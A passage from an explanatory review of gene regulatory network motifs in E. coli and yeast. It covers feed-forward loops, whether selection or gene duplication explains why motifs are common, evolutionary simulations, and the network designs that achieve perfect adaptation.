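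Deleting the site also stops a second repressor, GalR, from binding there. GalR is the stronger of the two, since cells without its gene had 6.5 times the normal output, compared with 2.6 times for cells without GalS. But nothing appears to regulate GalR, so its level should stay about the same when glucose runs out. A constant repressor lowers production from the beginning and can't make it start strongly and then slow down, so the loop through GalS is still the best explanation. The result is also impressive because the FFL behaved as the equations for three isolated genes predict, even though the galactose system contains several other feedback loops.

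### One wiring, many behaviors

A map of a cell's network isn't enough to determine what each motif does. The arabinose and flagella genes both have a coherent FFL with three activating arrows, but it delays switching on in the arabinose system and switching off in the flagella system. The incoherent FFL can produce a pulse over time, and Kaplan, Bren and colleagues (2008), in *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes*, showed that it can also make a gene's output rise and then fall as the input gets stronger.

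Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) made a similar case in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* about the bi-fan, in which two regulators control the same two genes. They modeled five variants with about 30 equations each. Four used combinations of activation and repression documented in yeast, and the fifth changed an AND gate to an OR gate. Under steady inputs, one variant passed its two inputs to its two outputs. Another gave an output only when both inputs were on, and a third, with the same arrows and signs, needed only one. The responses to hour-long pulses also differed in size, steepness and timing. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior.

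This is a strong objection to inferring function from a map that shows only arrows, and most motif counts use such maps. It is weaker against the work on FFLs by Alon's group, which specifies signs and gates before making a prediction. Much of the variation among the bi-fans came from changing these details.

But even a diagram with signs and gates leaves out the effect of a transcription factor's other binding sites. Copies bound there are not available to regulate the factor's own gene. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* (2014) calculates that when this load is large, self-repression can slow a gene down instead of speeding it up. *Controlling gene expression timing through gene regulatory architecture* (2022) finds that binding strength and the number of extra binding sites can change the response times of self-regulating genes by orders of magnitude. Some of those sites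 may be decoys that regulate nothing, so they would not appear in a wiring diagram.

*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) examines every possible three-gene circuit in a simplified model. Each gene is either on or off, and a table sets its next state for each of the eight on/off combinations of the three genes. Three tables of eight entries make 24 binary choices, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits. These circuits have 104 distinct wirings, counting those in which genes regulate themselves and ignoring whether each link activates or represses.

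Payne and Wagner defined a function as a pair of states, the one a circuit starts in and the fixed one it ends up in, or as a set of such pairs that one circuit can produce. Every wiring could perform at least 12 functions, half could perform about a thousand or more, and the fully connected wiring could perform 28,990. No single function dominated any wiring's repertoire.

But this definition misses much of what makes the FFL interesting. In the model, an FFL can perform 64 functions, and three genes with no links at all can perform exactly the same 64, because the definition covers only where a circuit starts and ends, not the delays, pulses or faster responses that happen along the way. Payne and Wagner also note that treating activation and repression as different arrows would produce more wirings, some with fewer functions.

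### What the arrows do settle

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, studied the same 104 wirings in the same kind of on-off model but asked about the overall shape of the dynamics. Does a circuit always end in the same state, or does the outcome depend on where it starts? Does it come to rest or keep cycling? To measure the first property, they grouped the eight starting states into basins, where all the states in a basin lead to the same fixed state or cycle. The basin entropy is

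*S* = −Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln *s*<sub>i</sub>,

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the starting states in basin *i*. It is zero when every start leads to the same outcome and grows as the outcomes become more divided.

In this model, an FFL without self-regulation can have 128 sets of rules. All of them lead to a single resting state, so their basin entropy is zero. A three-gene cycle can have 64 sets of rules. Some lead to a single resting state, some have several possible outcomes, and some repeat every 2, 3 or 6 steps. Across all 104 wirings, those with a three-gene cycle tended to have more varied dynamics than those with only an FFL.

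The result for the FFL also holds when genes have graded activity rather than being simply on or off. If A is steady, B's production is steady, so B settles at one level. C then has steady inputs and settles at one level too. This is true whatever the signs, gates and thresholds, because no arrow leads back to an earlier gene. An FFL alone therefore has no lasting memory and can't keep oscillating under a steady input. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* reaches a similar conclusion using a score for how reliably a wiring is stable. All eight kinds of FFL get the top score of 1, while the three-gene cycle scores low.

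Ahnert and Fink also link these properties to how common the motifs are. In four real networks, motifs with simpler dynamics tended to be more overrepresented, with correlations of about −0.8. However, Ahnert and Fink correlated the changes from each motif to the next in a numbered list of 13, so the correlations depend partly on the order of the list.

The table shows how much each further piece of information adds for an FFL.

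| What we know about the FFL | What we can predict |
|---|---|
| The arrows | C settles at one level under a steady input, with no memory or lasting oscillation |
| The signs as well | Whether the two paths reinforce or oppose each other |
| The gate as well | For three activating arrows, whether the delay comes on switching on (AND) or off (OR) |
| The rates, thresholds and load as well | How long the delay lasts, or how large and fast a pulse is |

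Even the first row holds only if the map is complete. If B also activates its own gene, the circuit can have a memory, and section 2's maps miss many self-links and most feedback through proteins. A loop that does appear on a map makes memory or oscillation possible but guarantees neither, as the self-activating gene with *s* = 1.5 shows.

### One function, many wirings

To show that a task requires a particular wiring, we have to infer the wiring from the function, rather than the function from the wiring. If many wirings can do a job, the job alone can't explain why one of them is common. In Payne and Wagner's model, 77% of the functions were possible with more than one wiring. A function with a single starting state and end state was possible with 89% of the 104 wirings on average.

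Adding requirements narrowed the choice quickly. On average, only 42% of wirings could handle a given pair of starts and ends, and the share kept falling as the sets grew. The largest set, in which all eight states stay as they are, was possible with just one wiring, where each gene regulates only itself. Added requirements also narrow the ways a real cell can switch a gene on quickly. If speed is the only requirement, rapid breakdown of the gene's protein, self-repression and an incoherent FFL all work. If the cell also has to avoid wasting resources on rapid breakdown, the first option no longer works. And if the protein is an enzyme that cannot bind DNA, it cannot repress its own gene directly, so only the incoherent FFL remains.

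## Were the motifs selected, or did they arise as by-products?

Biologists who explain a motif by its usefulness are usually making an argument in three steps. For the feed-forward loop (FFL), it goes like this:

1. *E. coli* has more FFLs than shuffled versions of its network.
2. An FFL with an AND gate ignores brief signals, which can save a cell from making proteins it doesn't need.
3. Therefore, FFLs are common because natural selection favored cells that ignored brief signals.

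The first step depends on the map and the null model, and experiments support the second for a few genes. But even if both are true, the third doesn't follow, because selection may have kept the three links for separate reasons. A cell saves protein if it makes the activator AraC only when glucose is low, which is a reason for CRP to regulate AraC. It saves more if it makes the arabinose-digesting enzymes only when glucose is low and arabinose is present, which is a reason for both CRP and AraC to regulate the enzymes. These three links form an FFL whether or not the delay affects the cell. Camas and Poyatos (2008) argue more generally in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* that even if selection kept every link, we can't conclude that it kept each motif as a working unit.

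The loops may also be common because mutation produces them easily. Biologists call such a by-product a spandrel, after the roughly triangular gap between an arch and the frame around it, which comes with the arch whatever artists later paint there. In 2006, Solé and Valverde suggested that motifs are spandrels, a side effect of how genomes grow. *Evolving complexity* (2019) likewise urges biologists to "seriously reconsider" selection as a main driver of network evolution.

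### Copying a gene copies its connections

Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. If the extra copy includes the DNA where transcription factors bind, it starts out with the same regulators as the original. If the gene encodes a transcription factor, the new protein also starts out with the same targets.

In a single FFL with genes A, B and C, duplicating C produces two FFLs and a bi-fan, because A and B now regulate both copies. Duplicating B as well brings the number of FFLs to four. In general, if every copy keeps all its links, the number of FFLs is the product of the numbers of copies of A, B and C.

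Scruse, Arnold and Robinson (2026), in *Counting Subnetworks Under Gene Duplication in Genetic Regulatory Networks*, calculate how fast such patterns multiply when each duplication picks a gene at random. Suppose we start with the three genes of one FFL and make three duplications. The resulting six genes can divide among the three families in ten ways, which Scruse and colleagues prove are equally likely. Three of the ways have family sizes of 4, 1 and 1, giving 4 FFLs. Six have sizes of 3, 2 and 1, giving 6 FFLs, and one has three families of 2, giving 8. The average is

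(3 × 4 + 6 × 6 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 5.6.

The number of genes has doubled, but the expected number of feed-forward loops (FFLs) has risen more than fivefold without any selection. With nine genes, the expected number is 16.5.

Real gene copies lose some of their links. A copy of C joins a new FFL only if it keeps both incoming links, which happens a quarter of the time if each link survives independently with probability 1/2. Scruse and colleagues allow for this loss by giving each gene family its own probability of passing the pattern on. They derive the average and variance of the resulting pattern counts, which researchers could use as a null model that includes genome growth.

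Exact copying can only multiply an FFL that already exists. In a chain where A regulates B and B regulates C, no amount of duplication will link A to C. Self-regulation gets around this. Suppose B regulates itself and C, and the cell duplicates B. Each copy of B now regulates the other, and both regulate C. If a mutation then destroys one of the two links between the copies, the two copies and C form an FFL. This could happen often, since 76 of the 135 transcription factors in Camas and Poyatos's map of *E. coli* regulate themselves. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* shows how a few duplications, new links and deletions can turn the simplest possible graph into three common motifs.

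An ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its entire genome about 100 million years ago, so the yeast's network can be used to estimate how much duplication contributed to its motifs. Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, traced almost a fifth of the bi-fans in 442 large clusters to that event. They also found 43 clusters in which one of the two regulators controls the other. These clusters contain 1,773 FFLs, 19% of which came directly from the genome duplication.

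A change to a single link can create just as many feed-forward loops (FFLs). If two regulators already share 119 targets, a new link from one to the other creates 119 FFLs. So a large excess of FFLs may result from only a few evolutionary events.

In *E. coli*, duplication explains less. Most of its transcription factors have relatives in the same genome, but according to *Horizontal gene transfer and the evolution of transcriptional regulation in Escherichia coli* (2008), these relatives usually arrived from other bacteria rather than being copied from a gene already in *E. coli*'s network. In the human network, *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* reports a strong excess of FFLs involving gene pairs from whole-genome duplications, but no excess for pairs from smaller duplications. Both kinds of duplication copy genes, so the difference must also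 depend on what happens to the genes and their links afterward.

### Evolution with selection turned off

Links can also come and go through mutations in the short DNA sequences that transcription factors recognize. Lynch (2007) compared the rates of gain and loss, in an argument that *ncDNA and drift drive binding site accumulation* summarizes. If a binding site has *n* bases and each mutates at rate *u*, mutation destroys the site at a rate of *un*. New sites appear at a rate of *unL*/4<sup>*n*</sup>, where *L* is the length of DNA in which a site could work. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore

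α = 4<sup>*n*</sup>/*L*.

With 10-base sites and 100 bases of usable DNA, α is about 10,000, the value given for bacteria. In mammals and land plants, which have far more DNA between genes, it is about 0.001. Links should therefore build up in a mammal even if they do nothing. In a bacterium, mutation destroys sites much more readily than it creates them, so a site that has lasted a long time probably benefits the cell. This suggests that selection preserved individual links in *E. coli*, but not necessarily that it favored the motifs they form.

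Several groups have simulated how whole networks evolve without selection. In 2006, a Dutch team, Cordero and Hogeweg, asked whether FFLs could become abundant even if selection did not favor them, according to National Geographic's *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him*. In the title of their paper, they describe FFLs as a side effect of genome evolution.

*Neutral forces acting on intragenomic variability shape the Escherichia coli regulatory network* (Ruths and Nakhleh, 2013) describes a more detailed model based on the *E. coli* genome. Ruths and Nakhleh simulated 1,000 networks for millions of generations with mutation and random drift but no pressure from the environment. The networks developed substantial trends in the number of links per gene, in clustering and in motifs, all of which biologists had attributed to adaptation. Nakhleh told R&D World that "you do not need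 to invoke adaptation to explain what you are seeing," but he also said the model could never rule adaptation out.

Ruths and Nakhleh show that mutation and drift *can* produce such patterns, just as experiments on the arabinose genes show that feed-forward loops *can* be useful. To tell what selection adds, we need to run the same simulation with and without it.

Chapel and de Boer (2026), in *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination*, did this for a different property, the number of transcription factors that share control of a gene. In their model, 20 transcription factors regulate one another and 200 target genes, so each individual has 20 × 220 = 4,400 binding strengths that can mutate. The closer an individual's target genes are to their ideal activity levels, the fitter it is. Populations of 1,000 evolved for a million generations, with ten replicates for each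 condition. In the runs without selection, the program chose parents at random instead of by fitness.

Chapel and de Boer measured a gene's regulatory complexity using the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. If *R*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that factor *i* is bound to the gene, with the *n* factors in order from weakest to strongest, the complexity is

*C* = 1 − Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*R*<sub>i</sub> / (*n* Σ*R*<sub>i</sub>).

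If *k* of the 20 factors bind equally well and the rest do not bind at all, the complexity *C* is *k*/20. Complexity leveled off at about 0.55, as if 11 of the 20 factors shared control equally. It reached a similar level whether the environment was stable or changing, whether or not parents mixed their genes, and whether selection was on or off. In stable environments, selection only slowed the approach to that level.

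A rough calculation suggests that the number comes mostly from mutation. The model allows the natural logarithm of each binding strength to range from −5 to 5. If mutation spreads a gene's 20 binding strengths evenly over that range, and all the factors are at the model's baseline concentration, *C* is about 0.58. Selection hardly changes this because many combinations of strengths give a gene the same activity. If one factor binds more weakly, another can bind more strongly to compensate.

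If we had seen only the populations that evolved under selection, we might have concluded that complex regulation was an adaptation. But the result doesn't carry over directly to motifs. Chapel and de Boer did not count feed-forward loops or include gene duplication, and they rewarded steady levels of activity, which any of their interchangeable factors could help achieve. Filtering out a brief signal depends on timing, so selection for it could restrict the wiring much more.

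### Selecting for a filter

The most direct test for the FFL is *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology* (Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues, 2019). Earlier work had found that gene duplication enriches networks for FFLs in general, but not specifically for the common kind with three activating arrows. Xiong and colleagues asked whether this kind evolves when cells need to ignore brief signals, and whether it also evolves when they don't.

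Xiong and colleagues simulated a genome down to the DNA letters that control each gene. Each gene has a control region of 150 bases in front of it. Each transcription factor binds to a particular sequence of eight bases, and binds more weakly if one or two of them are wrong. Mutations can change the control DNA, the sequence a factor recognizes and how tightly it binds. They can also duplicate or delete genes, and change how fast a gene's RNA and protein form and break down. Individual molecules appear and disappear at random, as in a real cell. The parameter values come from yeast where possible.

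An outside signal acts like an activating transcription factor, and the cell responds by making an "effector" protein. The effector's gene needs two activators bound at once. Two copies of the same activator are enough if both can bind, but if the two sites can be filled only by two different activators, the gene has an AND gate.

Each simulated cell faces two environments. In one, the signal stays on and the effector is beneficial. In the other, the signal lasts only 10 minutes and the effector is harmful. A mutant replaces the current genotype if its estimated fitness is high enough. Because the estimates vary randomly, a less fit mutant occasionally replaces a fitter genotype.

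The runs ended in two distinct groups, one with high fitness and one with lower. FFLs with AND gates evolved often in the high-fitness group but not in the other. To check that the AND gate was responsible, Xiong and colleagues broke it in 25 high-fitness runs by adding a binding site in front of the effector gene. The cells then responded slightly better to lasting signals but did worse with brief ones, and their overall fitness fell.

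The comparison with three control conditions is the most informative part:

- In the first, there was no selection, and every mutation spread.
- In the second, there were no brief signals. Selection favored making the effector when the signal was on and not making it when the signal was off.
- In the third, brief signals occurred, but responding to them did no harm beyond the cost of making the protein.

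Feed-forward loops with AND gates were much rarer in all three controls. The first control shows that mutation and duplication alone do not account for these loops in this model, and the other two show that simpler kinds of selection don't either.

FFLs without AND gates did appear in the controls, largely because weak binding sites often arise by chance. A random eight-base sequence has exactly two mismatches with probability 28 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75², or about 0.0038. There are 137 possible positions in front of each gene and two directions to read them in, so each factor should have about one weak site in front of every gene. Most of the FFLs in the controls disappeared when Xiong and colleagues stopped counting these weak sites, but the AND-gated FFLs in the high-fitness runs did not. So by-product loops and selected loops can exist in the same genome, and a map that draws an arrow for every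 binding site doesn't distinguish them.

This is good evidence that selection for ignoring brief signals would produce FFLs, but it doesn't show that the ancestors of *E. coli* or yeast were under such selection. Xiong and colleagues also began with the easiest case they could devise. The signal could act directly on the effector gene, and the gene always needed two activators, so only one intermediate factor and the AND gate had to evolve.

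### The unexpected diamond

In a real cell, a signal often reaches its target only through other transcription factors. When Xiong and colleagues ran 238 simulations in which the signal could not act directly on the effector, some networks evolved a second solution, a four-node "diamond" in which the signal activates two factors and the effector gene needs both. Of the 30 runs with the highest fitness, 18 evolved an AND-gated FFL and 26 evolved an AND-gated diamond, so some evolved both. Diamonds without an FFL were also common in runs with low and medium fitness, which suggests that diamonds are easier to evolve than FFLs.

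A diamond filters out brief signals if one of its two factors builds up faster than the other. Its two paths are equally long, but their different speeds have the same effect as the short and long paths of a feed-forward loop. Breaking the AND gate lowered fitness in diamonds too.

The two motifs behaved differently in the control runs. With weak sites excluded, AND-gated FFLs without a diamond evolved only when cells had to ignore brief outside signals. AND-gated diamonds evolved even more often without such signals than with them. Xiong and colleagues think this is because cells produce false signals of their own, when a factor appears by chance while the outside signal is off. In a diamond, the two factors have to appear independently to set off a false response, whereas in an FFL the fast one can activate the slow one. The FFL also takes longer to respond, and this delay is unnecessary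 when most internal false signals are very short.

This weakens the adaptive argument, because even if cells need to ignore brief signals, that need alone doesn't explain why they have FFLs instead of diamonds. Diamonds aren't more common than expected by chance in the gene networks of bacteria or yeast, but they are in signaling networks, where proteins modify one another directly, and in networks of neurons.

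Xiong and colleagues suggest that part of the mismatch could come from the maps. Their simulation treats the signal as a transcription factor, but real outside signals are something else, such as a sugar molecule. A map that omits the signal shows a diamond as two factors with a shared target, but still shows an FFL made of two factors and a target as an FFL. So a gene network could contain many useful diamonds that a motif count would miss.

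### Two equally good ways to make a pulse

*Differences in evolutionary accessibility determine which equally effective regulatory motif evolves* (Xiong, Gerstein and Masel, 2020) uses the same approach to compare two ways of producing a pulse. In the incoherent FFL, the signal activates the repressor, whereas in a negative feedback loop, the effector activates its own repressor.

The simulation rewarded a low starting level, a fast rise, a peak of the right height and a fall afterward. Incoherent FFLs and feedback loops reached similar fitness under every condition, but incoherent FFLs generally evolved more often, except when selection favored a tall pulse. This is probably because the effector protein is too scarce early in a run to do much to activate a repressor, while the signal can activate one. Once the cell makes a lot of the effector, the feedback loop becomes easier to evolve,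 usually from a circuit that contains both motifs.

If this explanation is right, genes at the output of negative feedback loops in real cells should be more active than those at the output of incoherent FFLs. Xiong, Gerstein and Masel found this pattern in yeast. Looking for it is a better test than checking whether the motif could be useful, though finding it doesn't prove that the yeast circuits evolved the same way as those in the model. In their model, selection favored cells that made a pulse, and search bias determined which wiring made it.

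### Sorting the loops in *E. coli*

Camas and Poyatos examined feed-forward loops (FFLs) individually instead of seeking one explanation for all of them. Their map of the *E. coli* regulatory network has 681 operons, 1,109 links between different operons and 232 FFLs. In 119 of these FFLs, both regulators are hubs with at least ten target operons each, so chance should produce some of these loops.

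A comparison of all 253 pairs of hubs with shuffled networks found only ten pairs that share significantly more targets than expected. In five of those pairs, one hub regulates the other. Of these five, only MarA and SoxS are relatives whose shared targets arose through duplication. The other four pairs have well-documented joint functions, such as building flagella or respiring without oxygen. Chance overlap or duplication can explain 73 of the 119 feed-forward loops between hubs.

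But when B has few targets, it forms FFLs much more readily than it does in shuffled networks. Camas and Poyatos measured this by dividing B's number of FFLs by the largest number it could form, which is the number of its regulators times the number of its targets. With two regulators, five targets and three FFLs, for example, the score is 3/10. Factors with fewer than five targets had the highest scores.

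Some feed-forward loops (FFLs), in which A regulates B and both regulate C, arise from the layout of the chromosome. B and C are often neighboring genes transcribed in opposite directions from a shared stretch of DNA. A single binding site in that stretch can let A regulate both genes. If B also binds there, it can regulate both itself and C. One new site for A is then enough to complete an FFL, without selection for the loop.

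But layout can't easily explain the 40 FFLs in this group whose target lies elsewhere on the chromosome. Under generous assumptions, gene duplication could account for at most 15 of them. In 20 of the remaining 25, A is CRP, and B usually responds to one particular sugar. The targets of these FFLs have closely related functions. In the arabinose system, for example, one nearby set of genes encodes enzymes that break down the sugar, while two distant sets encode different pumps that bring it into the cell. Selection is the more likely explanation for these FFLs, though it may have favored a response to the combination of low glucose and a particular sugar, with the delay as a by-product.

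The comparison still relies on shuffled networks, so it does not prove that the 73 feed-forward loops between hubs are by-products. A loop that chance could have produced may still be useful to the cell, and Camas and Poyatos say it is hard to rule out selection for these loops.

Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, ask instead why two of the eight kinds of FFL are so much more common than the others. They argue that these two are the best at taking on new functions. For each kind, they calculated how often different parameter values produce each of six responses, such as a quick pulse or a gradual rise. A kind that almost always gives the same response is hard to adapt, while one that gives all six equally often is easily disrupted. They therefore predicted that kinds between these extremes would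 be the most common. Their predictions correlated with the real frequencies at 0.91 in *E. coli* and 0.94 in yeast.

Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because there are only eight data points and two are much larger than the rest. The formula also depends on an odd choice. Widder and colleagues measured how peaked each set of responses is, using kurtosis, and took the midpoint between the extremes, about 1.3, as ideal. The common incoherent FFL has a kurtosis of −1.7, but they ignored the minus sign, which puts it close to the ideal. If we keep the sign and use the distance from the midpoint, that FFL drops from second to sixth in the predictions.

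Widder and colleagues' simulations of mutation are stronger evidence. All eight kinds of feed-forward loop were robust, but the two common kinds changed function most readily as mutations accumulated. They conclude that neither selection for a fixed function nor growth without selection is enough to explain the pattern. If they are right, these two kinds may be common partly because lineages that had them could adapt more easily when conditions changed.

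### Which claims hold up for which motifs

The **single-input module**, a regulator with a group of targets that no other factor regulates, is no more common overall in *E. coli* than expected by chance. Camas and Poyatos found 27, compared with an expected 30.5. *Dynamic Changes in Subgraph Preference Profiles of Crucial Transcription Factors* points out that duplicating a gene along with its control DNA directly creates such a module. However, a few modules are unusually large, mostly those that respond to emergencies such as heat or DNA damage. Their targets are rarely related to one another, so duplication is unlikely to have produced these modules, and selection is a more likely cause.

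The case that the **bi-fan** was selected as a circuit is weak, because it has no characteristic function and gene duplication readily produces it. Selection may still explain why particular pairs of transcription factors share so many targets. In *E. coli*, five pairs share unusually many targets without regulating each other, and four of these include IHF, a protein that bends DNA and so helps other transcription factors work.

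**Self-regulation** is far more common in *E. coli* than expected by chance, so an artifact is unlikely, and it has measured benefits in speed and steadiness. Its distribution also fits a useful role. Among factors that no other factor regulates, seven of the eight hubs regulate themselves, while those with few targets rarely do. The case for selection is plausible but less direct than for the FFL, because the studies described here do not compare how often self-regulation evolves with and without selection for speed.

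The best-supported claim about the feed-forward loop (FFL) is that selection for ignoring brief signals can produce AND-gated loops with three activating links, while mutation alone rarely does so in the same simulated genome. It is less certain that such selection explains the loops in living cells. *Impact of Transcription Units rearrangement on the evolution of the regulatory network* compared 30 genomes of bacteria related to *E. coli* and found that the three links of an FFL tend to persist or disappear together more than three random links do, which suggests that selection acts on the whole loop. In yeast, though, *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola, 2005) found no immediate functional or evolutionary counterpart to the excess of motifs.

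Links could also persist together because their genes take part in the same process, such as digesting one sugar, whether or not the loop's timing matters. *One hub-one process* suggests testing this with a null model that shuffles the links but keeps genes that share a process close together in the network. The paper predicts that some of the excess FFLs would then disappear.

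## When does a task force a particular internal structure?

Cells could do most of the jobs described so far in more than one way. For example, they could filter out brief signals with a diamond instead of an FFL. Showing that a task requires a particular structure therefore means ruling out the alternatives. The best proofs of this kind in biology concern perfect adaptation, in which an output returns to exactly its earlier level after a lasting change in input.

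### How bacteria get used to a chemical

*E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which point it in a random new direction. When it senses more of an attractive chemical, such as a nutrient, it tumbles less and so keeps going the same way. This kind of navigation is called chemotaxis. If the concentration stays at the new level, the tumbling rate soon returns almost to its previous level. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, this lets the cell respond to further changes over a wide range of concentrations without saturating.

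The cell detects the attractant with receptors. Active receptors cause tumbling, and the attractant makes them less active. An enzyme called CheR slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the methyl groups. When the attractant level rises, the receptors gain methyl groups until their activity returns to normal.

A circuit can return to exactly its old output level if two effects of the input cancel. Suppose the output settles at 1 + *au* − *bu*, where *u* is the input and the second effect takes longer to appear than the first. If *a* and *b* are equal, the output always returns to 1. But if *a* is 1, *b* is 0.9 and *u* is 5, it settles at 1.5. Cells would have trouble keeping *a* and *b* equal, because the amounts of their proteins vary.

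The first mathematical models of bacterial adaptation needed this kind of fine-tuning, as Singhania and Tyson (2023) recount in *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*. In 1997, Barkai and Leibler proposed a model without fine-tuning, in which receptors returned to the same activity at any level of the attractant, even when the parameters varied over several orders of magnitude.

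Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested this idea in 1999 by changing the levels of chemotaxis proteins in cells, including varying CheR from about half to about 50 times its normal level. The cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt changed a great deal, but after a stimulus, the cells still returned to the tumbling rate they had before it.

### Why the return is exact

The model works by integral feedback, which engineers also use in thermostats and cruise control. Let *y* be the output and *y*<sub>0</sub> the level it should return to. The circuit also contains a quantity *z* that changes in proportion to the error:

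d*z*/d*t* = *k*(*y* − *y*<sub>0</sub>).

At a steady state, *z* is constant, so the right-hand side is zero and *y* = *y*<sub>0</sub>. Neither the input nor the rates at which the cell makes and loses *y* appear in this equation, so none of them can affect where *y* ends up. The name comes from calculus, because *z* adds up (integrates) the error over time.

For example, suppose *z* reduces the output, so that

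d*y*/d*t* = *u* − *z* − *y*,

and *y*<sub>0</sub> is 1. With an input of 5, the circuit rests at *y* = 1 and *z* = 4. If the input jumps to 8, *y* rises at first, which makes *z* grow. The circuit can come to rest again only when *z* reaches 7 and *y* is back at 1. Ordinary negative feedback, in which *z* is simply proportional to *y*, can't do this. If *z* is always 9*y*, the output settles at *u*/10, so when the input goes up by 60%, the output does too.

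A molecule can act as the integrator if the output controls how fast the cell makes it, while the cell removes it at a constant rate, however much of it there is. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* notes that this can happen when the enzyme that breaks the molecule down is always working at full capacity. In chemotaxis, it is the making that is constant. In Barkai and Leibler's model, CheR always works at full capacity and adds tags at a rate *v*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If *M* is the number of tags and *A* is the receptors' activity,

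d*M*/d*t* = *v* − *cA*,

so the activity always returns to *v*/*c*. The attractant does not appear in this formula, but CheR does, because more of it means a larger *v*. That fits the experiment, in which the amount of CheR affected the usual tumbling rate but not the return to it.

Yi and colleagues analyzed the model as integral feedback and identified four assumptions that exact adaptation depends on, including that CheR works at full capacity. Singhania and Tyson quote Yi and colleagues' warning that relaxing any of the four "results in a deviation from exact adaptation."

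Integral feedback also leaves much of the circuit undetermined. It does not set how fast the cell adapts, and Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) treat the best speed as a separate problem in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. In *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) write that most bacteria have more complex chemotaxis pathways than *E. coli*, with several versions of its chemotaxis proteins.

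A swimming cell needs to detect whether conditions are getting better or worse, and a circuit with integral feedback responds to changes over time. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests that exact adaptation could be a consequence of sensing those changes reliably. If so, the circuit may have evolved to sense change rather than to adapt, and we would have to ask what sensing change requires.

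### Every circuit with three nodes

Barkai and Leibler showed that integral feedback works, but left open whether other designs do too. Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) looked for alternatives in *Defining network topologies that can achieve biochemical adaptation* by checking every possible circuit of three enzymes. Enzyme A receives the input, C gives the output, and B can regulate both. Each of the nine possible links, including those from an enzyme to itself, can be activating, inhibiting or absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 circuits. *A Characterization of Scale Invariant Responses in Enzymatic Networks* explains that the input has no route to the output in 3,645 of them, which leaves 16,038.

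Ma and colleagues simulated each circuit with 10,000 random sets of parameters, or about 160 million simulations in all. To pass, a circuit needed a sensitivity above 1 and a precision above 10. For example, if the input rose by 20%, the output had to change by more than 20% at its peak and then settle within 2% of its original level. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* reports that only 395 circuits, about 2.5% of those tested, adapted robustly.

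All of the 395 contained at least one of two designs. One is a negative feedback loop in which B acts as an integrator. The other is an incoherent FFL in which the level of B is proportional to that of A. Suppose A activates both B and C, and B represses C:

d*B*/d*t* = *pA* − *qB*,

d*C*/d*t* = *rA*/*B* − *sC*.

B settles at *pA*/*q*. The ratio *A*/*B* is then *q*/*p*, so C always settles at *rq*/(*ps*), whatever the input.

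We can see why there are only two designs without a computer search. Suppose the input changes slightly and the circuit settles again, with C back at exactly its old level. Let *b*<sub>A</sub> be the effect of a little more A on the rate at which B changes, *c*<sub>B</sub> the effect of a little more B on the rate at which C changes, and so on. For B and C to be steady again, the small changes in A and B, Δ*A* and Δ*B*, have to satisfy

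*b*<sub>A</sub>Δ*A* + *b*<sub>B</sub>Δ*B* = 0,

*c*<sub>A</sub>Δ*A* + *c*<sub>B</sub>Δ*B* = 0.

A and B can't both have stayed the same, because then nothing would offset the new input. So the two equations have to be compatible, which requires

*b*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>B</sub> = *b*<sub>B</sub> × *c*<sub>A</sub>.

If both sides are zero, either *b*<sub>B</sub> is zero or A has no route to C. When *b*<sub>B</sub> is zero, B's rate of change does not depend on B's own level, which makes B an integrator. If neither side is zero, *b*<sub>B</sub> is normally negative, because a cell usually loses more of a molecule when it has more of it. The path from A through B to C must then have the opposite sign to the direct path from A to C, which makes the circuit an incoherent FFL.

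This reasoning does not depend on the chemistry, but the chemistry affects which links the circuit needs. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* reports that circuits of transcription factors fall into the same two families. However, cells lose transcription factors in proportion to their amount, so *b*<sub>B</sub> can be zero only if something compensates for the loss, for example, by B activating its own gene. If d*B*/d*t* = *kBC* − *mB*, then B is steady at a nonzero level only when *C* = *m*/*k*. So a gene circuit needs a self-activating link that an enzyme circuit does not.

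### Networks of any size

A search like Ma's can't handle much larger networks. Five nodes have 25 possible links, which allow about 850 billion circuits. Araujo and Liotta (2023) note in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures* that signaling in real cells can involve hundreds or thousands of proteins. They had already solved the problem with algebra in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (2018). Their solution starts from a larger version of the compatibility condition above, which can have up to (*n* − 1)! terms for a network of *n* nodes, or 362,880 for ten nodes.

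Each term corresponds to a route from the input to the output, combined with feedback loops and the effects of nodes on themselves. The terms must sum to zero for every input without parameter tuning. Araujo and Liotta found that only two kinds of groups of terms can do this independently of the rest. An opposer module has one or more integrators in a feedback loop, and a balancer module splits the signal into parallel routes that cancel where they meet again. Together, these modules must handle every route from the input to the output, however large the network is. A network that combines both kinds needs at least five nodes, so Ma's search could not have found one.

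An integrator does not have to be a single molecule, either. In a design by Khammash and colleagues called antithetic feedback, two molecules bind and inactivate each other. The cell makes the first at a constant rate *μ* and the second at a rate *θy*, which depends on the output:

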